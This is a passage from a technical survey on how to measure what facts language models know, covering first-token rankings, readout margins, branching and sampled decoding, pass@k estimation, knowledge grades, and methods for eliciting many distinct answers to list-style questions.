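These gains are correct answers, so they are better evidence than Hits@k, but they are far smaller than the gap between accuracy and Hits@k. On the DBpedia head, Llama-3-70B's accuracy is 81 points below its Hits@100, and the filter closes 12 of those points. For Llama-3-8B, it closes 4 of 81. The filter tries only one token per question, so it may miss answers further down the ranking, but the size of the gap is consistent with the suspicion that many hits don't lead to correct answers.

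The filter presumably also adds wrong answers, which accuracy doesn't show. Llama-3-8B gave uninformative responses to at least 50 of every 100 DBpedia questions, and the filter added about 4 correct answers on the head. So fewer than one in ten of the skipped responses became correct answers, and most of the rest presumably became wrong ones. Some of the new correct answers will be guesses too, since a model that has to name something is sometimes right. Asking the model the same questions with and without the "unsure" option is one way to find out how much the option itself suppresses. The 2024 version makes no such comparison, but the 2026 version by Tao and colleagues includes experiments designed to measure the suppression.

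### A stricter matching rule

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, replace shared characters with a list of accepted names. For each question they take the dataset's aliases for the gold answer, usually 5 to 20, and write each one in six ways (as given, in lower case and capitalised, each with and without a space in front). The first tokens of all these strings form a set $S$, typically of 12 to 20 tokens. They then add up the probabilities of the tokens in the set:

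$$P_{\text{mass}} = \sum_{v \in S} P(v \mid q).$$

A wrong answer passes their test if $P_{\text{mass}}$ is at least 0.2. This is much stricter than requiring a place in the top 100. Since probabilities sum to 1, the token at rank 100 has a probability of at most 0.01, and usually far less.

Yeom's team put 3,000 short questions to each of nine models trained to follow instructions. Between 16% and 47% of the wrong answers passed, and the share rose with model size. But in about four-fifths of these cases, the model had chosen a token from the set and then continued to a wrong answer. For example, it began with "Adam", as in Adam Smith, and continued to Adam Levine. A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model linked the question to the economist. Some of these answers may also be right, because the software marks an answer wrong if it contains none of the names on the alias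 list.

In only 2.9% to 10.2% of wrong answers, a correct first token had substantial probability but a different token ranked higher. This can happen when the probability is split among several correct first tokens. Asked about Saint Basil's Cathedral, a model gave "Saint" 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115, almost half in total, but greedy decoding chose "Mos" at 0.312.

That example suggests a simple fix, grouping the tokens by answer and choosing the most probable group. Yeom and colleagues tried this with the top 50 tokens. It corrected 2.4% of the first-token losses in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B and 1.8% in that of Qwen2.5-72B. The Llama model had 170 such losses, so this fixed about 4 questions out of 3,000. The results were slightly better for the versions without instruction tuning, at 5.7% and 6.7%. In the large instruction-tuned models, nearly all of the correct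 answer's probability is already on one token, and the wrong token typically has about one and a half times as much. Most of these errors resemble the invented case of Seattle and Olympia, where the model gives the wrong city a higher probability.

### How a correct token loses at the final step

Explaining why the wrong token wins requires looking inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers called the hidden state. After the last layer, the final readout computes a score for each token $t$, $h \cdot w_t$, by multiplying the hidden state $h$ by a fixed list of weights $w_t$ for that token. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), whose paper has the same main title as the study by Sok and colleagues, *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied this step in eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tested each model on 500 questions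 from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works.

They first checked whether the correct token was detectable before the readout, using hidden states from the middle and later layers to test whether it scored above decoys, which were answers to other questions about the same relation. A trained reader detected it in 27% to 31% of the failures. The same reader trained on random labels detected it in 10% to 15%, so roughly half of the apparent detections, or somewhat fewer, do not require knowledge of the answer. Two other readers gave rates between 23% and 43%, but the three often detected the correct token on different questions, and all three detected it in only 10% to 16% of failures.

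The outcome at the readout depends on the selection margin, the gold token's score minus the score of its strongest rival:

$$m = h \cdot w_{\text{gold}} - h \cdot w_{\text{rival}}.$$

The gold token loses whenever $m$ is negative, however clearly it showed up in earlier layers. If $\bar h$ is the average final hidden state over many questions, the margin splits into two parts:

$$m = \bar h \cdot (w_{\text{gold}} - w_{\text{rival}}) + (h - \bar h) \cdot (w_{\text{gold}} - w_{\text{rival}}).$$

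The part with $\bar h$ alone is a standing preference that doesn't depend on the question, and the remainder is specific to the question. The standing preference favoured the wrong token in 67% to 82% of failures. This is partly expected, since the wrong token is by definition the one that won. The preference was also correlated with how common a token is in ordinary text, but common tokens were not the main obstacle. When Ruscio and Thompson removed the component of the hidden state associated with frequency, the gold token came first in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% after a random change of the same size.

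Raising the correct token's support in the hidden state to the median level among the model's own correct answers moved it to first place in 83% to 92% of failures. Lowering the rival's support to its usual level did so in only 3% to 8%. Most failures therefore come from too little support for the correct token rather than from an unusually strong rival.

This edit doesn't show that the model knew the answers, because the experimenter has to supply the gold token. The same edit would presumably put many wrong names first as well. The edit also worked slightly less well on failures where the logit-based reader had detected the gold token than on comparable failures where it hadn't. If detection meant that the model was close to producing the answer, one would expect the edit to work better where the token had been detected.

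A different experiment comes closer to showing stored knowledge. For each model, Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 facts it got right under one prompt format and wrong under another. About three-quarters of the way through the layers, they copied the hidden state from the successful prompt into the failing one and let the model finish. The correct first token then ranked highest in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the hidden state came from a different question. The support for the answer came from the model itself, and the prompt's wording determined whether that support reached the output. The samples are small, though, and include only facts the model could already produce under some prompt.

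A correct first token often did not lead to a correct answer. When the models wrote complete answers after the edit that strengthened the gold token, the first token was correct in 83% to 93% of failures, but the whole answer was correct in only 31% to 38%. Even a perfect method for choosing the first token would leave most of these answers wrong, which is a serious problem for any metric that checks only the first token.

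These figures come from the October 2026 revision. The original March 2026 version processed the final hidden state incorrectly and reported that the edit almost never worked on Qwen2.5-3B. The corrected figure for that model is 91%, and Ruscio and Thompson have withdrawn their claim that models fall into two types.

### When to inspect the top tokens

Inspecting the top tokens takes little compute, since one run of the model gives the probability of every possible first token. It works best for answers with a short, distinctive beginning, such as "Olympia", and for checking whether "unsure" or a filler word ranks above a likely answer. It also indicates whether sampling is worth trying, since a token with probability 0.3 will almost certainly appear in ten samples at temperature 1, while one at rank 80 probably won't. The first token isn't enough to identify long answers, dates, or names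 that begin with a common word.

The alias sets that Yeom's team used are a better basis for matching than three shared characters. A token should count only if it is exactly the first token of an accepted name, and hits on tokens that also begin other plausible answers, such as "Saint", should be counted separately. It is safer to report the token's probability along with its rank, and to keep $k$ at 5 or 10. Where possible, the tester should also add the matching token to the prompt, let the model complete the answer and mark the whole answer. Because this step uses the gold answer to pick the token, its result is useful for diagnosis but can't replace a measure of accuracy.

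The control is to score each ranking again against the gold answer to a different question about the same relation, leaving out pairs of questions that share an answer. If the correct answers scored hits on 87% of questions and the answers from other questions on 80%, only the 7-point difference would be evidence that the model knows something about the particular subject. Completed answers need their own chance baseline, described in the section on lucky guesses.

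## Drawing many answers to one question

Inspecting the first token shows how an answer might start, but not whether the model can finish it. To find out, a tester has to collect several complete decoding paths for the same question, either by sampling at random, searching for the most probable paths, or making the model start with different tokens.

### Sampling, beam search and branching

Independent sampling starts over for each answer, so answers repeat. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) drew ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small open Google model. When the answers were short, 30 to 50% of them duplicated an earlier one. Duplicates waste compute if the aim is to find new answers, but they help to estimate how probable each answer is.

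Beam search is deterministic. It keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial answers, extends each by one token, keeps the most probable results, and repeats. In the invented example where greedy decoding starts with "S" and misses Olympia, a beam search of width two keeps both beginnings after the first step and finds that Olympia is the most probable answer. The resulting paths always differ, but two of them may be surface forms of the same name. They can also leave out much of the total probability. Fadeeva and colleagues found that the ten best paths held more than 84% of it on only 22.7% of the trivia questions.

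Branching varies only the first token. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, describe the following procedure:

1. The software gives the model the question in a plain question-and-answer format and lists the $k$ most probable first tokens, with $k = 10$ by default.
2. It starts one path with each of these tokens and completes it with greedy decoding.
3. It locates the answer within each path, for example by taking the last number in an arithmetic solution.
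4. It computes a confidence score for each answer.
5. It returns the answer with the highest score. In a more stable version, it first adds up the scores of all the paths that reach the same answer.

The confidence score is the average gap between the two most probable tokens over the answer. If $A_j$ is the set of answer tokens in path $j$, and $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are the highest and second-highest probabilities at step $t$, then

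$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{|A_j|} \sum_{t \in A_j} \left( p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)} \right).$$

Suppose the answer is "60", written as two tokens. If the top two probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05 at the "6" and 0.80 and 0.10 at the "0", the score is (0.85 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.775.

Branching always reaches an answer whose first token ranks second, however improbable that token is. In the invented example where Seattle has a probability of 0.5 and Olympia 0.3, the second path is Olympia at any temperature. But each first token leads to only one answer. If Seattle and Spokane both start with the token "S" and the model continues it to Seattle, branching at the first token never produces Spokane.

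### From reasoning tasks to general questions

Wang and Zhou built the method for reasoning tasks, and their best results come from paths in which the model works through a problem before answering. In one task, the model must say whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year. For Nicolas Cage, greedy decoding gave "odd", with a confidence of 0.117. The path that began with his birth year, 1964, ended in "even" and scored 0.949. Over 100 celebrities, the largest PaLM 2 model got 57% right with greedy decoding and 95% with branching. Picking the most probable of the ten paths gave only 55%, so the improvement depended on choosing the path by its confidence score.

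Ordinary sampling did worse than branching. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the open model Mistral-7B got 9.9% right with greedy decoding, 12.9% with a majority vote over ten samples, and 25.1% with branching. Wang and Zhou explain that the samples nearly always began by answering directly, so their first tokens varied little.

The score is less suitable for short factual answers. All ten paths share the same probabilities at the first step, because only the question precedes it. If the answer starts there, the published formula gives every path the same first term, so the one-token answers "Seattle" and "Olympia" get the same score. But Wang and Zhou list slightly different scores for "Even" and "Odd" (0.207 and 0.198), so their software may handle this case differently. They also caution that the score could be less precise for open-ended answers.

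*GCoT-Decoding* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adapts branching to general questions. Because the top few tokens often lead to near-copies of the same mistake, the method picks first tokens at ranks 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, up to rank 89 for ten paths. If the probability of a later token falls below 0.2, the method goes back a step and tries two alternatives. It then adds "So the answer is:" to each path and computes the confidence of the text that follows, giving more weight to paths with longer reasoning. Finally, it groups answers with similar meanings and returns one from the group with the highest total confidence.

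The table shows how often the response contained the gold answer, first with greedy decoding and then with the new method:

| Task | Gemma-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a supplied passage) | 42.8% → 54.6% | 60.6% → 67.2% | 67.2% → 71.4% |
| BARQA (working out what a word in a text refers to) | 36.6% → 37.7% | 39.7% → 44.1% | 44.4% → 38.9% |
| Auto Categorization (naming what several things have in common) | 16.8% → 24.6% | 16.0% → 20.0% | 29.0% → 30.5% |

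Of the three tasks, only Auto Categorization requires the model to answer without a text. One of its questions lists the Austro-Italian War, the Jacobite rebellion and the Franco-Spanish War. The paths from the top three tokens led to answers about diplomacy, while "Historical wars" appeared at rank 8 with a confidence of 0.81. The highest confidence among the first three was 0.22. Categorizing such a list is closer to recalling facts than reading a passage is, but none of the tasks includes closed-book questions about facts such as a person's spouse.

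Most of the gain on SQuAD came from grouping the answers. When Luo and colleagues took the most confident path without grouping, Gemma-7B scored 41.9%, slightly below its score with greedy decoding. Going back at uncertain tokens added only 1.9 points. Checking whether the right answer is among the paths requires neither the confidence score nor the grouping.

### Temperature, truncation and the number of samples

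The best temperature depends on how many answers the tester draws. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that a small code-writing model did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with 100. Only one of the 100 attempts has to be right, so variety helps more than it does with a single attempt.

Many systems also truncate the distribution, deleting improbable tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. If Seattle has probability 0.5 and Olympia 0.3, top-p sampling with $p = 0.8$ keeps only these two, so if the right answer were another city, it would never be drawn, however many samples were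 taken.

Awad, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Sampling*, measured how much truncation removes. They took 100 moderately rare English words, such as "crimson" and "nodding", and found ten passages containing each word in books published before 1919. They gave the model the text leading up to the word and checked whether truncation would keep each of the word's tokens. Their Word Coverage Score is the share of passages in which truncation keeps the whole word.

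Under default or recommended settings, 22% to 57% of the words were out of reach in all ten of their passages, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the highest Word Coverage Score, at 23%. The instruction-tuned Gemma-4-E4B had the lowest, at 5.9%, while its base version scored 17.3% with the same settings.

These percentages don't apply to facts, because a novelist's sentence usually allows several good words, and choosing "red" over "crimson" doesn't show that a model lacks knowledge. Truncation can still block a correct name, because a name can appear only if every one of its tokens is kept, and a long name has more tokens that could be removed. Testers should therefore turn truncation off to measure what a model can produce, and copy a product's settings to measure what its users will see.

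Drawing more samples lets the test detect rarer answers. An answer with a probability of 0.1 needs 29 samples for a 95% chance of appearing at least once, and one with a probability of 0.01 needs about 300. The computation adds up quickly. In the PaLM 2-S study with ten prompts per question, Gekhman and colleagues ran the model 170 times for each fact, more than 15 million times in all.

### The greedy answer and the average sample

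Sampling does not usually make a single answer more accurate. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding with the average score of 16 to 128 samples at temperature 1 without truncation. The models it tested are now old. Its tests included MixEval, which combines existing tests with short reference answers; MMLU-Redux, a corrected multiple-choice test of academic subjects; and HumanEval, a programming test.

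| Greedy score / average sample | MixEval | MMLU-Redux | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.2 / 88.8 | 82.6 / 82.4 | 89.6 / 84.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.6 / 72.5 | 47.8 / 50.7 | 58.5 / 31.8 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 76.2 / 76.2 | 64.4 / 61.7 | 67.7 / 48.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 69.8 / 70.0 | 49.7 / 48.4 | 37.8 / 25.9 |

On the two tests closest to factual knowledge, the gap is at most three points, and Llama-3-8B does better with sampling on MMLU-Redux. On programming, the same model scores almost 27 points lower with sampling. Song and colleagues attribute the small gap on the first two tests to their narrow range of possible answers. Answer length probably matters too, since one badly drawn token can break a program.

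A small gap between the averages can hide large differences on individual questions. A model might answer some questions correctly in nearly every sample and others in only one sample out of thirty. Researchers capture those occasional successes with pass@k, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one of k samples.

### How pass@k works

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, averaged over questions. At $k = 1$ it equals the average accuracy of a single sample. Chen and colleagues used it for programming problems, counting an answer as correct if the program passed a set of tests. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

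The simplest way to measure pass@10 would be to draw ten answers per question and check whether any is right, but the result for each question would depend heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number $n$ of answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of $k$ from those $n$ would include a correct one. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible selections, of which $\binom{n-c}{k}$ contain only wrong answers, so

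$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The tester computes this for each question and averages the results. Suppose that 3 of 100 samples are correct. At $k = 1$ the estimate is $1 - 97/100 = 0.03$. At $k = 10$, most of the factors cancel, which leaves

$$1 - \frac{90 \times 89 \times 88}{100 \times 99 \times 98} \approx 0.27.$$

Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed rate into $1 - (1 - c/n)^k$, which gives 0.26 here, produces a biased estimate. The error can be large when $n$ is small. If the true chance of a correct answer is 0.1 and the tester draws only ten samples, this formula gives 0.49 on average, while the estimator with binomial coefficients gives the true pass@10 of 0.65 on average.

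An unbiased estimate can still be far off for a single question. If 3 of 100 answers are correct, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, which corresponds to a pass@10 between 0.06 and 0.59. These errors largely cancel in an average over thousands of questions, but they matter to someone checking a particular fact.

### What a high pass@k means

Counting a success requires a way to recognise the correct answer. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle pick the best of $k$ samples. In programming, the oracle can be a set of tests, which a programmer can write without having a working program. For a factual question, the oracle is the gold answer, which someone who needs to ask the model doesn't have.

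Most of the gain can disappear without the oracle. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample and 77.5% when using the tests to choose from 100 samples. It solved 44.5% when the choice was instead the sample with the highest average log-probability per token. The section on choosing one answer from many describes a similar problem with 1,000 samples per factual question.

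A pass@k score is therefore an upper bound on the accuracy of any method that selects from $k$ samples. It also directly measures how exposed a fact is when someone wants it hidden, as in unlearning, because an attacker may be able to check candidate answers elsewhere. It doesn't measure how useful the model is to a person who asks once, and it counts a correct blind guess as a success (discussed in the section on lucky guesses).

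*LUMOS* (2026), which applies pass@k to parametric knowledge, notes that the metric also does not account for how probability is spread over the responses. For the question with 3 correct answers in 100, pass@10 is 0.27 whether the other 97 answers are all "Seattle" or 97 different names. A majority vote would fail in the first case but succeed in the second, where the right answer is the most frequent one.

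As $k$ grows, a success becomes weaker evidence that the model knows the answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that, as $k$ grows without limit, pass@k becomes the share of questions that the model has any chance of answering correctly. Without truncation, softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that knows nothing would eventually reach 100%. The paper's alternative, Cover@τ, is the share of questions the model answers correctly with probability at least τ. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, and the weight shifts towards τ = 0 as $k$ rises. At $k = 100$, half the weight lies below τ = 0.007.

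Suppose that model A always answers 30% of the questions correctly and never gets the others right, while model B has a 5% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. Model A scores 30% at every $k$. Model B scores 5% at $k = 1$ and more than 99% at $k = 100$. Which model looks better depends on the $k$ the tester reports.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a study of training for reasoning, reports pass@k at 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 because the score for one attempt can rise while the score for many falls. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32 to keep repeated guessing from dominating the score. Both papers use problems that require reasoning. Short factual answers are often easier to guess, which is a reason to stop at a smaller k or to measure the guessing rate.

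### Sorting facts into grades

Researchers can also use samples to sort individual facts by how reliably a model produces them. Gekhman and colleagues sorted the PaLM 2-S results in the opening section this way into four groups, which they call, from most to least reliable, highly known, maybe known, weakly known (only sampled answers are ever right) and unknown. For example, the model reliably named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind. For the capital of Toledo District, however, it gave the right answer, Punta Gorda, under some prompts and Belmopan under others.

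The mix of grades varies widely between relations:

| Question | Highly known | Maybe known | Weakly known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is it located in? | 56% | 33% | 6% | 5% |
| Who is this person married to? | 22% | 20% | 15% | 44% |
| Where was this person born? | 5% | 24% | 19% | 53% |
| What type of music does this artist play? | 3% | 45% | 25% | 26% |

The model answered only 3% of the music questions reliably, but it completely missed just 26%. It probably guessed some answers correctly, since a few genres cover many artists. The label "weakly known" is therefore much better evidence that the model knows a fact when the question asks for a spouse than when it asks for a genre.

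Gekhman and colleagues checked the grades by fine-tuning the model on other facts and testing it again. It then got 98% of the highly known facts right, 68% of the maybe known, 14% of the weakly known and 2% of the unknown. Accuracy fell from each grade to the next, as expected, but the model still usually got weakly known facts wrong. Exact matching also rejected some correct answers. Of 100 rejected answers that the researchers checked, 10 were paraphrases or correct at a different level of detail.

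A fact's grade depends on the amount of testing. More samples move facts out of the lowest grade, and more prompts move facts out of the highest. If each sample has a 0.01 probability of being right, 16 samples miss the answer 85% of the time and 160 samples miss it 20% of the time. A fact that the greedy answer gets right under 90% of prompts has a 73% chance of passing three prompts in a row, but only a 35% chance of passing ten.

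Temperature alone can change a fact's grade. Suppose the right answer is a single token with a probability of 0.01, and the leading answer has a probability of 0.5. At temperature 1, 160 samples have an 80% chance of including the right answer. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between the two probabilities, from 1/50 to 1/2,500. The right answer then has a probability of at most 0.0004, and 160 samples have at most a 6% chance of including it. The fact would probably be graded weakly known at temperature 1 and almost certainly unknown at 0.5, the temperature that Gekhman and colleagues used.

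Among later studies, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) keeps the four grades, while *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) uses three, for questions the model answers correctly always, sometimes or never.

In *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Fang and Tang (2025) sort facts into six grades, based on one greedy answer and six sampled answers. They divide the unknown facts by whether the wrong answers are all different, partly repeated, or all the same. Unlike pass@k, this distinguishes guessing from consistent error. In their tests, more accurate models had more facts that were highly known, but also more facts on which every answer was the same wrong one.

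With only six samples, an answer with a probability of 0.1 is absent from all of them 53% of the time, so the scheme would often class it as unknown. Fang and Tang acknowledge that the number of samples and the temperature could change the grades. One of their worked examples breaks their own rule by classing a question as unknown although one of the five sampled answers is correct. They also label a fact "maybe known" when the greedy answer is right and the samples are wrong, whereas Gekhman and colleagues use that label when the greedy answer is right under only some prompts. Shares of "maybe known" facts from the two schemes are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and questions.

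## Questions with many right answers

Most of the questions so far have had one gold answer. A request such as "name some computer scientists" has thousands of right answers, and the aim is to collect as many different ones as possible. A correct name counts even if it ranks 60th, so the tester needs a way to get past the few names the model produces most readily.

Repeated sampling is a slow way to collect the many right answers to a question, because models tend to return to the same names. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that each further round of samples added fewer new names, and that for many queries a single person accounted for most of the responses. Many valid answers never came from any of the models tested.

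### Why wrong tokens rank among the right ones

Another option is to work down the ranked list of possible first tokens, since each can start a different answer. Peng, An and Shang (2024), in *Correlation and Navigation in the Vocabulary Key Representation Space of Language Models*, tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that the few top-ranked tokens were usually good, but those in the middle of the ranking were not.

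Their explanation concerns the final readout, where each token's score is $h \cdot w_t$. Only the hidden state $h$ changes with the prompt, so two tokens with nearly identical weights $w_t$ get similar scores for almost any prompt.

Suppose the model is asked for black and white animals. "P" ranks first because it can begin "Panda". "Q" hardly ever leads to a correct answer, but it also ranks high because both tokens are single capital letters and so have similar weights. With invented numbers, let $h = (2, 1)$ and let the weights be (3, 1) for "P", (2.8, 1.1) for "Q" and (1, 3) for "Or", which could begin "Orca". The scores are 7, 6.7 and 5, so "Q" ranks above "Or" even though "Or" is more likely to lead to a correct answer.

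To measure the effect, Peng and colleagues sorted the whole vocabulary into 1,024 clusters of tokens with similar weights. One cluster contains the capital letters and another contains positive adjectives, while some have no obvious theme. The test prompts, called ProbeSet, cover 12 categories with five prompts each, such as "scientist", "computer scientist" and "German scientist". For each prompt, they took the tokens ranked 11 to 100, completed each one with greedy decoding, and had GPT-4o judge the answer. They compared the tokens that shared a cluster with a top-ten token against the rest. The table shows six of the categories.

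| Share of tokens leading to a correct answer | Same cluster as a top-ten token | Other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomical objects | 49.2% | 71.8% |
| Scientists | 50.6% | 64.2% |
| Sports leagues | 50.1% | 60.4% |
| Landmarks | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| Countries | 61.7% | 68.6% |
| Cities | 65.5% | 69.9% |

The less accurate group also ranked slightly higher. For astronomical objects, its average rank was 54.4, against 56.7 for the more accurate group. The gap is small, so the main problem is that the ranking does not place the more accurate group higher.

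The pattern held in all 12 categories when the researchers drew five samples per first token instead of using greedy decoding. It was weaker in OLMo-7B-Instruct, another open model. In that model, tokens from other clusters did worse for cities and restaurants, and the two groups were within about a point of each other for landmarks, countries and companies.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence than these comparisons, which can't show that similar weights cause the errors. When Peng and colleagues trained the model on one correct first token, the total probability of tokens in the same cluster rose by about one percentage point on average, while the total for the other correct tokens fell by about the same amount.

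A further problem for Hits@100 is that a token can enter the top 100 by resembling a token near the top. Variants of one name take up other places. For example, four of the top 50 first tokens for infectious diseases led to "SARS-CoV-2", "Covid-19", "COVID-19" and "Coronavirus".

### In-context navigation

Peng and colleagues' remedy, in-context navigation, uses only the top of the ranking and changes the prompt to get a new one. It works as follows:

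1. The software asks the model for some computer scientists and takes the five most probable first tokens.
2. It completes each token with greedy decoding, as in first-token branching, which gives five answers.
3. It adds these answers to the prompt and asks for different ones. If Alan Turing was among the first five, the model now has to name someone other than Turing.
4. The model computes a new ranking, and the software takes the top five first tokens that it hasn't used before.
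5. It attaches each of these tokens to the original prompt, without the earlier answers, and completes it. This keeps the earlier answers from affecting how a name continues.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until it has run ten rounds and collected 50 answers.

Adding answers changed the hidden state's direction substantially, while rewording the request barely changed it. This suggests that a reworded prompt mostly leads to the same tokens.

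In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied what happens inside a model when it lists answers. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. At each step, the middle and later layers raised the scores of all three answers, including those already given. From about layer 28 of 32, the models lowered the scores of the earlier answers, so that a new one scored highest.

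This explains why adding answers to a prompt can bring out others: it lowers the scores of the names already given while the request continues to support the rest. Yan and Jia analysed only lists in which all three answers were correct, however. Llama managed this for 73% of countries but only 13% of artists and 15% of actors, so the mechanism may work differently when the model is short of answers. (Exact matching also rejected some correct titles.)

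### Results in twelve categories

Peng and colleagues compared navigation with three simpler methods that also produce 50 answers per prompt. One takes the 50 highest-ranked first tokens from a single ranking and completes each into an answer. Another rewords the request between rounds instead of adding answers.

The third, reranking, penalises tokens from clusters that have already appeared. It adds each token's rank within its cluster to its overall rank. If the first five tokens belong to clusters 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, the sums are 2, 4, 6, 5 and 7, so the fourth token moves ahead of the third. Reranking needs only one run of the model to rank the tokens.

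The table shows precision, the share of the 50 answers that GPT-4o accepted, averaged over the five prompts in each category:

| Precision on ProbeSet | Top 50 | Rewording | Reranking | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 76.4% | 76.8% | 78.0% | 91.2% |
| Scientists | 62.4% | 62.8% | 63.2% | 76.4% |
| Companies | 82.8% | 81.6% | 84.6% | 94.4% |
| TV channels | 71.2% | 72.0% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
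| Sports leagues | 60.4% | 59.6% | 61.0% | 71.6% |
| Countries | 74.4% | 74.8% | 75.4% | 82.8% |
| Cities | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.0% | 93.2% |
| Landmarks | 79.6% | 79.6% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Restaurants | 81.6% | 81.6% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
| Creatures | 91.0% | 84.8% | 90.8% | 92.0% |
| Diseases | 77.2% | 76.8% | 78.6% | 78.8% |
| Astronomical objects | 72.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 68.4% |

Navigation averages 83.3%, compared with 76.3% for the top 50 and 77.1% for reranking. Reranking directly counters the crowding of similar tokens but gains less than a point over the top 50, so crowding probably explains only a small part of navigation's advantage. Most of the advantage seems to come from using the tops of ten different rankings instead of one long ranking.

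The results for single categories rest on little data. Five prompts with 50 answers each give 250 answers per method, so the 0.2-point lead over reranking on diseases amounts to half an answer. The 4.4-point loss on astronomical objects is 11 answers. Even if all 250 were independent, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size, and they aren't independent, because the five prompts in a category overlap. The gain of 14 points on scientists is 35 answers, which is harder to put down to chance. (The section on running and reporting a fair comparison considers the significance of the results across categories.)

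GPT-4o's judgments matched existing labels on 92.7% of a reference set, and matched the researchers' own on 94.7% of 600 answers checked by hand. If it wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, a true difference of 10 points would be measured as 9. Such errors would shrink navigation's measured advantage but couldn't create it. They would matter more if GPT-4o accepted one method's typical mistakes, such as vague answers or invented names, more often than the other's.

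On astronomical objects, the result also depends on the metric. Navigation raises mean average precision from 76.0 to 78.0, and this metric gives extra weight to correct answers early in the list. The early answers are therefore better, but more of the later ones are wrong.

Neither metric counts how many different correct answers a method finds, which matters to someone collecting answers. In the published lists for infectious diseases, the one from the top 50 tokens includes non-answers such as "What is" and "You're going", and three different names for plague. Without the non-answers and repetitions, it contains about 30 diseases, while the list from navigation contains about 40. Navigation finds considerably more distinct answers on this one prompt, even though the two methods' precision differs by less than two points over the whole disease category.

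### Plain listing as a baseline

The comparison above omits the most obvious alternative to navigation, which is to ask the model for a list of 50 computer scientists. But Peng and colleagues did test a version of navigation that takes only one token per round, and they treat it as equivalent to listing. This version did worse than taking five tokens in each of ten rounds.

Their version is more restricted than an ordinary list, though, because it never uses a first token twice. If "Alan" has led to Alan Turing, it can't also lead to Alan Kay. The researchers also appear to have chosen the ten-by-five setting after trying others on ProbeSet itself, which may favour that setting slightly. A fair test would compare how many distinct correct answers an ordinary list and navigation each produce with the same compute.

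Evidence from other tasks suggests that asking a model to list several answers is a strong baseline. Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, compared independent sampling with two alternatives at matched budgets: asking for several candidates in one reply, and asking for them one at a time while showing the model the earlier ones. Both alternatives produced more varied responses of similar quality. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains a model to put several answers into one response. For medical diagnoses, this covered more of the correct answers and used 56% as many tokens as generating the same number of answers separately, partly because separate responses repeated much of the same reasoning.

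Navigation does have one advantage over a list written in one go: an early mistake does less damage. When Peng and colleagues left earlier answers in the prompt while the model completed new ones, precision usually improved, but it sometimes fell sharply after a wrong answer. However, navigation requires the model to process a growing prompt ten times and to follow an instruction to name something else. The researchers warn that the method may fail with weaker models.

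ProbeSet can't show what share of all computer scientists a model can name, because it has no complete list to compare with. *ListQA* avoids this problem by asking questions whose full answer has 3 to 10 items, such as which films won a South African award between 2017 and 2022. One model named three of the four winners and one film that hadn't won, so its precision, recall and F1 were all 0.75.

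By this measure, models that simply list their answers leave many out. Without extended reasoning, the best model tested, GPT-5.4, had an F1 of 36.5. It scored 44.5 on simple lists and 24.9 when each item also needed details such as a year or a result. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 the Wikipedia page with the answer raised its score from 34.6 to 84.7, so formatting a list was not its main difficulty. Each model got only one attempt, so further attempts might recover some of the missing items.

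### Asking for everything about a subject

A tester can also let the model choose which facts to state. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, call this open knowledge evaluation. Their benchmark, BeQu, replaces "When was Martin Luther King born?" with a request for everything the model can state about him. It covers 10,000 subjects drawn at random from Wikipedia, and the main experiments use 500 of them.

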